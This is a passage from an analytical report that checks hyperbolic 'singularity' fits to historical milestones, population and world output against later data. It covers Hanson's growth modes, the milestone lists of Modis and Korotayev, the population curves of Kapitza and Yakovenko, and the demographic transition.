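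The value of β is also uncertain. The estimates come mainly from comparing different cities at about the same time, and a single city need not follow the same rule as it grows. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, the result for patents depends on which places count as cities. Patents increase faster than population among cities with more than 10,000 people, but the data are consistent with simple proportion when the minimum is 50,000. If β is 1, then ε is 0 and the city's growth has no singularity.

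Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the idea to a civilisation connected by the internet. They argue that it will eventually need a reset sooner than it can produce one, and will then collapse or regress. It can avoid this "burnout" if it recognises the pattern in time and chooses stability over growth. Like Panov's survivors, it would then stop expanding and be hard to detect from other planets.

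Wong and Bartlett argue that for β between 1 and 2 the total length of the cycles is infinite, so a civilisation that never missed a reset could last forever. There would be a final date only if β were above 2, which they think might happen if machines mainly interacted with each other. This is right if every cycle adds the same number of people, but if every cycle multiplies the population by the same factor, as in the example above, the total is finite for any β greater than 1.

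### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes an accelerating history without using a curve that has a singularity. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits world output over two million years with a few exponentials, each of which dominates for a time. It uses 54 estimates of output, and most of the early ones come from population figures because output per person changed little for most of history.

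His preferred model combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

With a = 1, the two add. A larger a makes the transition sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very slow. Hanson finds a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, while farming and industry improved each other.

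| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed compared with previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson includes brain size, which is not a measure of economic output, only for comparison. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, it would grow more than six-millionfold in a year. People would have little warning. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate in 2041 by 6 percent of its usual value, for example from 4 percent to 4.24 percent. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

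The date of the transition is much less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have started in 1976 or 1996. Using the number of doublings in brain size instead gives 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also refitted the model to data that stopped in 1900. The refit gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the transition to industry in 2060, forty years later than the fit to the full data did.

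Even the doubling time depends on the model. With a simple sum of four exponentials, the next doubling time is anywhere from 18 days to four years. Hanson (1998) first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, where he gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of his final version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

Both of Hanson's models fit better than the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. Their average errors are 1.8 and 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the hyperbola. But they have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three. The preferred model matches recent growth less well. In it, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, so the economy should then be growing at about the average of their rates, or 5.5 percent a year. In the decade before the pandemic, it grew at between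 3 and 4 percent.

The forecast of a two-week doubling time depends on industry reaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, which it hasn't done. Hanson puts the actual doubling time in the late twentieth century at about 15 years. That is 57 times faster than farming in the four-exponential model, and another jump of the same size would give a doubling time of about three months.

The evidence for separate modes is mixed. If history followed a single hyperbola, growth in every period should imply the same t*. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth between the years 0 and 500 implies a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implies the late twentieth century. These differences count against one smooth law, but estimates of ancient output are too rough to establish where one mode ended and another began.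 In a reply to Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman points out that rejecting ε = 1 does not rule out smaller positive values.

Hanson's model can also be checked against archaeology. In the model, growth sped up gradually from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established, whereas many archaeologists have proposed a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson cites research that found no such revolution, though he calls the data for these periods "pretty poor".

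Hanson's few exponential modes have no singularity, even at the transitions, but an endless series of ever-faster modes would have one. If each mode lasted nine doublings and was 150 times faster than the last, the next would take five months, the one after it about a day, and all the rest combined less than ten minutes. Hanson considers an infinite series unreasonable and thinks growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

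### Whether earlier transitions support another one

These versions share the idea of a new mode but differ on almost everything else:

| Version | Date | Basis for the date | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | Computer hardware | Superhuman intelligence, with unpredictable results |
| Kurzweil | 2045 | Computing trends | Human intelligence merged with machines |
| Panov | About 2000 to 2050 | Milestone series | Restraint and slower material growth |
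| Bettencourt and colleagues | Moves with each innovation | Growth equation for cities | Another cycle, or collapse |
| Hanson | 2032 to 2162, leaving out dates already past | Length of earlier modes | An economy that doubles in weeks |

Only Panov takes his date from a milestone series, but his formula has no term for a new mode of evolution. The idea that machine intelligence or a more restrained society will follow is an additional hypothesis. Korotayev and LePoire, who edited a book on the subject, report in *The Singularity in Big History* that researchers still disagree about whether change will speed up, slow down, level off or collapse after the date.

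A new phase doesn't require acceleration. *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition* places the great transformations of society exactly 1,893 years apart, with the last, the formation of a global society, in the year 3930. In that paper, "singularity" means a change in the nature of society, and no quantity becomes infinite.

Defenders reply that the carrier of growth has changed before. Genes once stored nearly everything living things had learned. Brains, language, writing and machines took over part of that work, and each change allowed faster growth. Nazaretyan argues similarly in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* that social evolution continues the direction of biological and cosmic evolution. This history is a good reason to doubt that human brains must be the last carrier.

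Past transitions are a poor reason to expect a new carrier of evolution at t*. On Panov's list, the first stone tools and the beginning of farming are ordinary points on the curve. No curve became infinite just before either of them, and the same law continued afterwards. By analogy, machine intelligence would be one more milestone under the old law, which is closer to Kurzweil's view than to Panov's. But the old law can't continue past t*, and if it has held for four billion years, as Panov believes, the record contains no example of what happens when it ends. Panov and his colleagues do describe one change of law, from the slowing evolution of matter to the accelerating evolution of life, but it began while change was slowing down, with no t* ahead.

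Hanson's output data also contain only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. A list of milestones traces the history that led to the people who wrote it, so it leaves out lineages that never found a faster way to grow. Brains grew in many animal lineages over hundreds of millions of years, but only one of those lineages developed science and industry.

If modes replace each other as Hanson describes, the next one should already exist as a small part of the economy that is growing much faster than the rest, and a forecaster can look for it. Farming populations grew for several thousand years before they dominated the world economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. A sector that makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year would add only about 0.1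 percentage points to growth at first, but it would be as large as the rest of the economy in about ten years.

Hanson notes that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, for instance because they run short of customers, workers or materials. A forecaster therefore has to find out whether a new sector can supply its own inputs, which doesn't require fitting a singularity time t*.

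## The reading that the date is an inflection

Korotayev's fits to the milestone lists put t* at 2029 and 2027, but he doesn't expect an explosion of change in either year. He reads t* as an inflection, after which major changes would keep coming at longer and longer intervals. He has many complaints about how Panov and Modis chose, described and dated their milestones, and says only the closeness of the fits made him take the lists seriously.

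### Why Korotayev expects slowing

His main evidence is population. The population curve has the same form as the milestone curves and nearly the same t*, and it left the hyperbola in the early 1970s without any explosion. He expects the milestones to behave the same way. He puts the turn for both population and world output at 1973, and cites studies that find technology and the economy slowing in recent decades. He also cites Sergey Grinchenko, who in 2001 calculated a singularity in 1981 for a similar list and treated the years since as deceleration.

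The milestone lists don't show this turn. Korotayev's formula for Panov's list gives a gap of 41 years after 1950, and the actual gap, to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, is also 41 years. On the Modis–Kurzweil list the formula gives 38 years after 1950, and the actual gap is 45. Both gaps include 1973, so if the pace of evolution had been falling since then, the fits should have started to fail at their last points, yet both are nearly perfect overall. Either the slowing hadn't yet affected the milestones, or the lists are too coarse to show it.

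Korotayev also reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin that would connect the two kinds of curve. Fomin found that in the human era, population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and that the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. The rate of milestones would then be proportional to population, so it would keep rising as long as population did. With Korotayev's constants, there would now be one milestone every 14 years. According to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, when there would be one every 11 years. The total number of milestones would have its inflection at that peak, more than fifty years after t*.

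### Modis's logistic curve

The physicist Theodore Modis reached the same reading earlier, using his own list. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted an exponential and a logistic to it, the logistic being an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. He preferred the logistic because of the quality of the fit and "common sense".

Modis wants to measure how much complexity each milestone adds to the world. He assumes that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and that all the milestones on his list are equally important. The complexity added is then 1 divided by the length of the following gap, in arbitrary units. This is the same number that Korotayev uses as the rate of milestones. Modis fits it with the slope of a logistic:

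f′(x) = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))·(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))].

Here x is a milestone's place in the list rather than its date, x₀ is the position of the peak, and M and α are constants. The curve rises exponentially at first, slows to a peak at x₀, and then falls as a mirror image of its rise.

The rival exponential fit is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in calendar time, so it has a singularity. Each milestone adds 2.1 times as much complexity as the last, so each gap between milestones is 2.1 times shorter than the one before, and infinitely many gaps fit in before about 2022. Modis's other fit is a rounded version of this singular curve.

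*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) lists the dates each fit gives for the milestones after the Internet, which Modis places in 1995. The last column comes from a refit in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), which counts AI as a milestone.

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit | Logistic refit with AI |
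|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 | – |

Modis at first argued that the exponential had failed because none of the five milestones it predicted had appeared. He then accepted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, which is 14 years later than the exponential predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic predicted. The exponential did worse overall, because it also predicted four more changes on the scale of the Internet by 2021, and it is hard to name even one. Korotayev's hyperbola for the same list does somewhat better. It puts the next milestone 17 years after 1995, in about 2012, and the milestone after AI should follow within three years.

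Modis says that the arrival of AI reinforces his conclusion that complexity is at its peak, but the fitted peak has moved. The original fit put it at the Internet, then the last milestone on the list, and the refit puts it about three quarters of the way from the Internet to AI. If every new milestone moves the peak later, the peak reflects where the list ends.

The refit uses only human history, starting with the domestication of fire. Modis collected 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT suggested and he checked, and grouped them into 14 milestones. He acknowledges that everything before the Renaissance follows a pure exponential, so the evidence for slowing comes from a few recent gaps between milestones. In the version of the list in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), the last five gaps are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The gaps shrank by an average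 factor of 2.5 per step up to the 103-year gap, but by only 1.5 per step over the last three steps.

This is evidence of slowing, but it depends on a few choices of date. Modis dates a milestone from when society began to feel its effects, which is why he puts AI in 2023. If he had dated it from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would be 17 years, 2.7 times shorter than the gap before it, and the most recent step would show no slowing.

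He argues for the decline by analogy with cream mixing into coffee. Disorder rises steadily, but the pattern is most complex halfway through, when swirls of cream fill the cup. Once everything has mixed, the liquid is easy to describe again. But the cup is a closed system approaching equilibrium, while the Earth receives energy from the Sun and radiates heat into space. The analogy also doesn't show how far through such a process humanity is.

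The dates also do not indicate what will happen. The biochemist Paul Boyer, who contributed to the original list, suggested two future milestones without dates, in which people first devastate other species and the environment and then disappear. Modis noted that these could match 2033 and 2078. He also suggested happier milestones for the same dates, with advances in AI and related fields in 2033 and teleportation or the creation of life in 2078.

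The logistic makes one testable prediction, which is that milestones should never come less than about 26 years apart. That gap corresponds to the curve's maximum, with the constants from either version of the refit. Nothing else on the scale of the Internet should therefore arrive before the late 2040s. If the next milestone came in 2030 instead, AI would, by Modis's measure, have added four times as much complexity as the Internet, and the curve would not have peaked.

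### Curves made of smaller curves

A single technology often follows an S-curve while technology as a whole accelerates, because a new S-curve starts as the old one flattens. Flattening in one technology, including AI, therefore doesn't show that change in general is slowing. In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, LePoire tries to combine S-curves with overall acceleration. He divides history into three phases according to how information is stored: in genes from about 5 billion years ago, in brains from 5 million, and in writing from 5,000. Each phase contains about six smaller transitions, each shorter than the one before by a factor of about three (the square root of 10), which makes each phase a thousand times shorter than the last.

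LePoire expects all three phases together to form the first half of one very large S-curve. He models this on the history of physics, grouping discoveries into fields such as mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum theory. Each field has its own S-curve, and the sequence as a whole advanced fastest in the early twentieth century. If history as a whole has its inflection in about 2000, the twenty-first century would bring about as much change as the twentieth did, and change would slow in later centuries.

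The physics example shows that nested S-curves can have an overall inflection, but not that history has reached one. LePoire notes that Modis's data could be either the first half of a logistic or a sequence ending in a singularity. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, he asks what determines how close a society gets to t* before it slows down, and answers that it depends on energy. Without coal and oil, growth might have slowed much earlier. With plentiful nuclear power, it might have continued closer to t*, unless institutions couldn't absorb new technology any faster. On this account, the date of the inflection depends on resources and institutions, which the fitted curve doesn't include.

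Leonid Grinin and Anton Grinin, who study long cycles in technology, find that the rate of major technological changes over the last 40,000 years also follows a hyperbola. Using only past events, they get a t* of 2018. They see some signs of a slowdown since the 1960s or 1970s, but they expect a strong new acceleration between the 2030s and the 2070s, with slowing only toward the end of the century. They think ageing populations will at first encourage new technology and later hold it back. When they add the changes their theory predicts to the data, t* moves 88 years later, to 2106.

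### Why an ordinary logistic doesn't fit

The usual equation for growth toward a ceiling K is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

An ordinary logistic has a percentage growth rate of r(1 − N/K), which is highest when N is close to zero and falls from then on. Its early growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time, so it can't produce doublings that get shorter.

World population growth sped up for thousands of years. Yakovenko finds that before 3000 BCE population took about 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. After that it rose above that exponential, while a logistic would have fallen below it. Modis gets a good logistic fit to population since 1950 and forecasts 9 billion in 2040, but growth was slowing for most of those years, and the same equation couldn't describe the centuries before.

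Modis recognises that a logistic in calendar time can't describe the milestones, so he uses the milestone number in place of the date. An inflection after a long hyperbolic rise needs a curve that begins as a hyperbola and bends only near t*.

### A ceiling on hyperbolic growth

The simplest such curve adds a ceiling to the hyperbolic law:

dN/dt = (N²/C)(1 − N/K).

While N is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is hyperbolic. As N approaches K, growth stops. The percentage growth rate is

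g = (N/C)(1 − N/K),

which is zero at N = 0 and at N = K, and highest halfway between, at N = K/2. The number of people added each year continues to rise for a while after that. It peaks at N = 2K/3, which is the inflection.

Korotayev's reading works best under this law. Suppose that C is 1.8×10¹¹, as in the 1960 fit, and that the ceiling is 10 billion. A forecaster who extends the line for 1/N when there are 1 billion people will find that it reaches zero in 200 years. The inflection comes after 205 years, so t* gives its date to within five years even though the forecaster does not know that a ceiling exists.

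The real population didn't behave like this. Percentage growth peaked in the 1960s, when there were about 3.3 billion people. If that was K/2, the ceiling K would be 6.6 billion, but the World Bank counted 8.062 billion people in 2023. Putting the peak in 1970, with 3.7 billion people, raises the ceiling only to 7.4 billion.

The predicted peak growth rate is also wrong. At 3.3 billion people, the hyperbola without a ceiling gives growth of 1.8 percent a year, and adding the ceiling halves this to 0.9 percent. Actual growth reached 2.1 or 2.2 percent, so just before the slowdown, population was growing faster than even the hyperbola without a ceiling predicts. Reducing C to less than half its fitted value would give the right peak, but the curve would then no longer fit the earlier centuries.

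LePoire proposes a slightly different law for long-run discovery. If y is the share of the ceiling already reached, it is

dy/dt = k·[y(1 − y)]²,

where k is a constant. It also begins as a hyperbola, but slows down sooner, and its percentage growth peaks at a third of the ceiling. LePoire doesn't apply it to population. If he did, the 1960s peak would imply a ceiling of 9.9 billion, surprisingly close to the United Nations projection. However, the peak growth rate would be only four ninths of the hyperbola's, or 0.8 percent, so the agreement is probably luck.

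### Kapitza's plateau

Sergei Kapitza changed the yearly increase instead of adding a ceiling. On the hyperbola, the increase is C/(t* − t)², which becomes infinite at t*. Kapitza added a constant to the denominator:

dN/dt = C/[(t* − t)² + τ²].

The cutoff τ is a number of years. When t* is much further away than τ, the extra term makes almost no difference. At t* itself, the increase reaches a maximum of C/τ² and then declines. Adding up the increases gives the population:

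N = (C/τ)·arccot((t* − t)/τ).

The arccotangent rises from 0 in the distant past to π/2 at t* and approaches π in the distant future. Population is therefore exactly half its final level at t*, which is also its inflection point. Kapitza's curve matches Korotayev's reading more exactly than the other population curves do.

Kapitza (2006), in *Global Population Blow-Up and After*, expected population to settle at about 14 billion, and attributed this to the pattern of growth itself, not to a lack of resources. He first dated the largest yearly increase to about 2007 and later to 2000. If t* is 2007 and C is again 1.8×10¹¹, a final level of 14 billion requires τ to be about 40 years. The formula then gives 3.7 billion people in 1970 and 6.2 billion in 2000, both close to the actual numbers. For 2023 it gives 8.7 billion, about 0.6 billion too many.

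### Yakovenko's peak

Yakovenko rounds off the line for 1/N. Instead of reaching zero at t*, it comes close and turns up again, which physicists call an avoided crossing:

1/N = √[(t* − t)² + τ²]/C.

Turned back into a population, this is

N = C/√[(t* − t)² + τ²].

In this version of the model, population reaches a maximum of C/τ at t* and then falls along a mirror image of its rise. The fit to data from 1700 to 2023 gives t* = 2030, τ = 32 years and a peak of 8.23 billion. The curve gives a population of 5.82 billion in 2062, the same as in 1998.

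For population, then, t* is a peak, not an inflection. The curve's inflection on the way up, where the yearly increase is largest, comes τ/√2, or about 23 years, before t*, which is in 2007.

This weakens Yakovenko's objection that neither of Kapitza's dates, 2007 and 2000, is compatible with 2030, when the straight line for 1/N reaches zero. The objection is fair to Kapitza's t*, because his curve should approach the same straight line in earlier centuries. But Yakovenko's own curve also has its largest yearly increase in 2007, and the two mainly disagree about what happens after that. Yakovenko's stronger objection is that Kapitza's curve doesn't match the data, and the excess in 2023 supports this.

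| Curve | Fastest percentage growth | Inflection | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola with a ceiling | 0.9% at 3.3 billion people | At 4.4 billion people | Plateau at 6.6 billion |
| Kapitza | 1.8% in about 1990 | 2007 | Plateau at 14 billion |
| Yakovenko | 1.6% in 1998 | 2007 | Peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, then decline |

The two time-based curves put the peak percentage growth rate twenty to thirty years too late, and both make it too low. They depart gradually from the hyperbola, while actual growth first rose above it and then fell well below.

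Yakovenko's peak already looks too low. At the average increase since 2020, about 75 million people a year, the World Bank's count would have passed his peak of 8.23 billion in the autumn of 2025. He warns that his fit applies to the World Bank's series, which runs slightly below the United Nations figures, but the difference is too small to make the forecast correct. By October 2026 the world's population was about 8.3 billion and still growing.

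The date of the peak is also in doubt. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) reports that the United Nations forecasts a peak in the mid-2080s followed by a slow decline. Even the early-peak case in energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) has 8.9 billion people in 2053. Yakovenko replies that the United Nations has been moving its expected peak closer to the present, and that a delay of a decade or two is tiny on the scale of human history. But his curve also requires population to fall by about 75 million a year on average between 2030 and 2062, as fast as it is now rising. He derives that decline from the symmetry of his formula rather than from estimates of births and deaths.

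His t* depends on how he chose to round the hyperbola, and another way of rounding it could give a different t* from the same population record. An avoided crossing always lies above the straight line for 1/N, so the line has to pass below the data, which makes t* early. When he tried setting t* to 2040 and 2050, no value of τ could fit the years after 2000.

Yakovenko uses Kapitza's formula for carbon dioxide because the gas stays in the air for centuries and he wanted a curve that couldn't fall. From 1700 to 2000, the amount in the air rose by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people. In his version, the yearly rise peaks at 2.9 parts per million at the inflection in 2030, then halves by 2070. He took 2030 from the population fit, so the carbon dioxide record doesn't supply an independent date for an inflection. He also calls the eventual levelling off an optimistic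 assumption.

### A human lifetime as the cutoff

Kapitza and Yakovenko both explain the size of τ by the length of a human life. On a hyperbola, the growth time (1 divided by the growth rate) equals the number of years left before t*, so it shrinks steadily. Yakovenko compares this with turbulence, in which large eddies break up into similar smaller ones until they are small enough for viscosity to dominate. He argues that population growth loses its regular pattern in the same way when the growth time shrinks to a lifetime. On his curve, the growth time never falls below 2τ, or 64 years.

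The idea does better than one might expect as a forecast from 1960. The original hyperbola reaches a growth time of 64 years in about 1963, close to when percentage growth peaked. The same method gives 1947 for a lifetime of 80 years and 1977 for a lifetime of 50. Unlike t*, a lifetime is known independently of the fitted curve.

A lifetime doesn't limit growth. At 2.1 percent a year, the growth time is 48 years, well below Yakovenko's minimum of 64. The biological limit, as Ediev pointed out, is the number of children women can have. Engineers know how viscosity turns motion into heat in turbulence, but neither Kapitza nor Yakovenko identifies a comparable process by which the length of a life would reduce births.

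The cutoff also fails for milestones, because the gap between them kept shrinking. By Korotayev's formula for the Modis–Kurzweil list, the gap fell to 64 years in about 1898, and on Modis's latest list it later fell to 46 and then 28 years. Even for population, a cutoff of one lifetime doesn't determine how growth ends. Kapitza and Yakovenko use the same cutoff, but Kapitza gets a plateau of 14 billion people and Yakovenko gets a decline from 8.23 billion.

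### Whether the early data contain the inflection

A century before t*, Kapitza's curve (τ = 40) lies 4.9 percent below the hyperbola, and Yakovenko's (τ = 32) lies 4.8 percent below it. Both differences are smaller than the average error of the 1960 fit, about 7 percent. Nobody could have detected the coming bend in data that rough, or told which of the two curves population would follow. A pure hyperbola that fits well is therefore equally compatible with a later plateau and with a peak followed by a decline.

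The slowdown is therefore an assumption that Korotayev and Modis add to the fit, just as Panov adds a new kind of civilisation. Part of the assumption is safe, because the rate of milestones can't become infinite, so it has to stop rising. But it doesn't have to fall afterwards. Milestones could keep arriving every 25 years indefinitely, and their total would grow in a straight line.

Evidence for an actual decline must come from records made after the curve begins to bend. The population records from that period are good enough to rule out both the simple ceiling and Yakovenko's peak. For milestones, the only such records are Modis's last few gaps, and the gap after AI has not ended yet.

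## What population and output did as the dates approached

Von Foerster and his coauthors set their date 66 years in advance, and demographers have estimated the world's population for every year since. The 1960 curve is therefore the only fit of this kind that anyone can check all the way to its singularity. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that date, whereas the formula predicted about 2 trillion a month earlier.

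The published margin of error for t* runs to the spring of 2032, but the formula already overestimates the population. Even with t* at that date and the constant unchanged, it gives about 30 billion people today.

### The 1960 curve and the count

The table compares rounded United Nations estimates with the populations that the 1960 formula, with its exponent of 0.990, gives for the middle of each year.

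| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Actual compared with curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +7% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | +12% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | +11% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | +4% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | −12% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | −38% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | −72% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | −98% |

For more than thirty years, the population was above the fitted curve. James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* checked the fit in *Science* in 1975, when the population was about 12 percent above the curve. Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, also in *Science*, checked it again in 1987, when the gap was about 7 percent.

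The curve overtook the population around 1994, but it failed earlier than two accounts suggest. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation was fairly accurate until about 1993, halfway to doomsday, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also calls it right until the 1990s. In 1993 the two numbers agreed almost exactly, at about 5.6 billion, but the curve was rising by 3 percent a year and the real population by about 1.5 percent. They matched only because the population had been ahead of the curve and was slowing down while the curve sped up.

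Forecasts changed a great deal in those years. As the world was passing 4 billion people, Keyfitz (1977) calculated in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* that two more doublings at the current rate would bring the population to about 15 billion by 2050. Twenty years later, Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) reported a study projecting that the population would reach perhaps 10.6 billion within 80 years and would probably never double again. On the 1960 curve, the next doubling would have taken less than 15 years.

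### Two peaks in growth

The population growth rate peaked at about 2.1 percent in 1962–63, 64 years before t*. The number of people added each year kept rising until about 1990, when it was a little over 90 million. It rose while the rate fell because the population was larger: 2.1 percent of 3.2 billion is 67 million, and 1.7 percent of 5.3 billion is 90 million.

The slowdown is easy to miss if the percentage growth rate is confused with the number of people added each year. OpenStax's *The Human Population*, a textbook chapter, notes that the world added two billion people in only 24 years, between 1975 and 1999, and expects the acceleration to weaken in the coming decades. But growth from 4 to 6 billion over that period is 1.7 percent a year, already well below the rate of the early 1960s. Yearly additions also peaked around 1990, about 17 years earlier than on the rounded curves of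 Kapitza and Yakovenko, which both put the peak in 2007.

### When more people stopped meaning faster growth

The best way to find the turn is to ignore the dates and plot the growth rate against the size of the population. On a hyperbola this gives a straight line that rises from zero with a slope of 1/C. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, made this plot with yearly data from 1800 to 2023. They found three periods:

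| Period | Change in yearly growth for each extra billion people | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1949 | +0.33 to +0.46 percentage points | 49% |
| 1950–1961 | No clear relation | – |
| 1962–2023 | −0.25 to −0.23 percentage points | 95% |

Until 1949, the growth rate rose with population, a pattern Bradshaw and colleagues call facilitation. They didn't fit a singularity, but they had found von Foerster's law again, in which the growth rate is proportional to population. Yakovenko's constant implies that the growth rate rises by 0.38 percentage points for each extra billion people. That is near the middle of Bradshaw and colleagues' range, and their line also passes close to zero growth at zero population. After 1962, the growth rate fell as population rose, and the points lie much closer to the fitted line.

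To check that bad data hadn't produced this result, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, adding random errors of up to 5 percent to the oldest figures and up to 1 percent to the newest. The signs stayed the same, but the slope for the early period came out about three times as steep, so the direction of that relation is more certain than its size.

Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, found the same turn in a record that starts in 10,000 BCE. They write the growth rate as

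(1/N)·dN/dt = r + sN,

where r is the growth rate of a very small population and s is the effect of each additional person. A positive s leads to a singularity, and a negative s makes the population level off. One line with a positive s fits the record up to the mid-1960s, and another with a negative s fits it afterwards. Lehman and colleagues trace the positive s to farming. People and their crops and animals each helped the other multiply, and farmers removed the predators, weeds and pests that would normally limit such a partnership.

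The exact year of the turn is less certain than the turn itself. China's great famine held world growth down around 1960, just before the peak, and a rapid fall in death rates after the Second World War had pushed growth well above its long-term trend. The regions also turned at different times. In Bradshaw and colleagues' analysis, Europe and North America, Latin America, and eastern and south-eastern Asia turned in the late 1950s or early 1960s, and the other regions turned after 1975, with sub-Saharan Africa last, in 2010.

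Both groups extend the falling line to the point where growth is zero. Lehman and colleagues get 10 to 12 billion people, some time in the next century. Bradshaw and colleagues get 11.7 to 12.4 billion, between 2067 and 2076. Those dates are too early for their own equation, because the growth rate falls toward zero as the population nears the ceiling. With a ceiling of 12 billion and a start of 8.06 billion in 2023, the equation gives about 10.6 billion people in 2070, and the population doesn't come within 1 percent of the ceiling until about 2160.

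Lehman and colleagues recall that the biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted S-curves to population data in the early twentieth century and predicted a series of such ceilings, all of which the population passed. In 1960, von Foerster had good reason to think that acceleration was the safer assumption. The new straight line is based on about sixty years of data and may not last longer than the old one did.

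### Why births stopped following output

Demographers call the underlying change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, and birth rates follow some decades later. Suppose a country has 35 births and 30 deaths a year for every thousand people, so it grows by 0.5 percent. Better sanitation, medicine and food cut deaths to 14, and growth rises to 2.1 percent even though the birth rate hasn't changed. Then births fall to 17 and deaths to 8, and growth drops to 0.9 percent. World population growth went through roughly these last two stages between the early 1960s and now.

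Ediev's explanation for both stages is that most children came to survive and parents then wanted fewer. Lehman and colleagues add that new contraceptives gave women more control, more women took paid work, and longer education led people to have children later. Among countries with at least 10 million people, every country where adults average fewer than 7 years of schooling has a birth rate high enough to replace the population. Where adults average more than 11 years, all but one have a birth rate below that level. Birth rates also tend to be lower in richer countries, so these figures alone can't separate the effect of education from that of income.

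Births fell further than was needed to offset the lower death rate and bring growth back to its old level. According to Shendruk, the world's birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and his coauthors said a cut of that size would be needed to hold the population steady, but the population is still growing, because people live longer and the large generations born earlier are now having children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, though the paper ends with a call for smaller families.

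The change broke one link in the feedback loop that economists use to explain hyperbolic growth. More people still had more ideas, and the ideas still raised output, but more output no longer led to more people, because families became smaller as countries became richer. The acceleration depended on every link, so it ended even though farming and technology were still improving.

Bradshaw and colleagues put more weight on the environment, and argue that the Earth can't sustain even today's population without major changes. They may be right, but shortage doesn't explain why population growth began to slow in 1962. By their own figures, humanity didn't start using more each year than the Earth could regenerate until 1970. Life expectancy rose throughout the slowdown, and growth fell fastest in the wealthier regions. The close fit between population size and growth after 1962 doesn't show that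 crowding caused the slowdown either. Population rose every year, so anything else that rose steadily, such as schooling, would fit the decline in growth about as well.

They also treat 2.5 billion, roughly the population when facilitation ended, as a number the Earth might be able to maintain. But the population at which people began to want smaller families doesn't measure how many people the land and climate can support.

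### World output since 1960

Growth in world output has slowed too, though much less clearly. The formula from the start of the report, time left = 1/(εg), also gives the growth rate g that a hyperbola requires at each date. With Roodman's ε of 0.55 and his median date of 2047, output should have grown by 2.1 percent in 1960, 3.2 percent in 1990 and 8.7 percent in 2026. Actual growth was about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and has averaged about 3 percent since 1980. Output grew faster than the curve requires until around 1990 and has grown more slowly since.

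As with population in 1993, the totals don't show this. From 1960 to 2019 the curve rises about eightfold, and the world economy grew by roughly the same factor. The fit used data up to 2019, so the match isn't a successful forecast. The growth rate is a better guide to where output is heading. With the same ε, growth of 5 percent in 1965 implied a singularity 36 years later, in about 2001. Growth of 3 percent now implies one about 61 years away, in about 2087.

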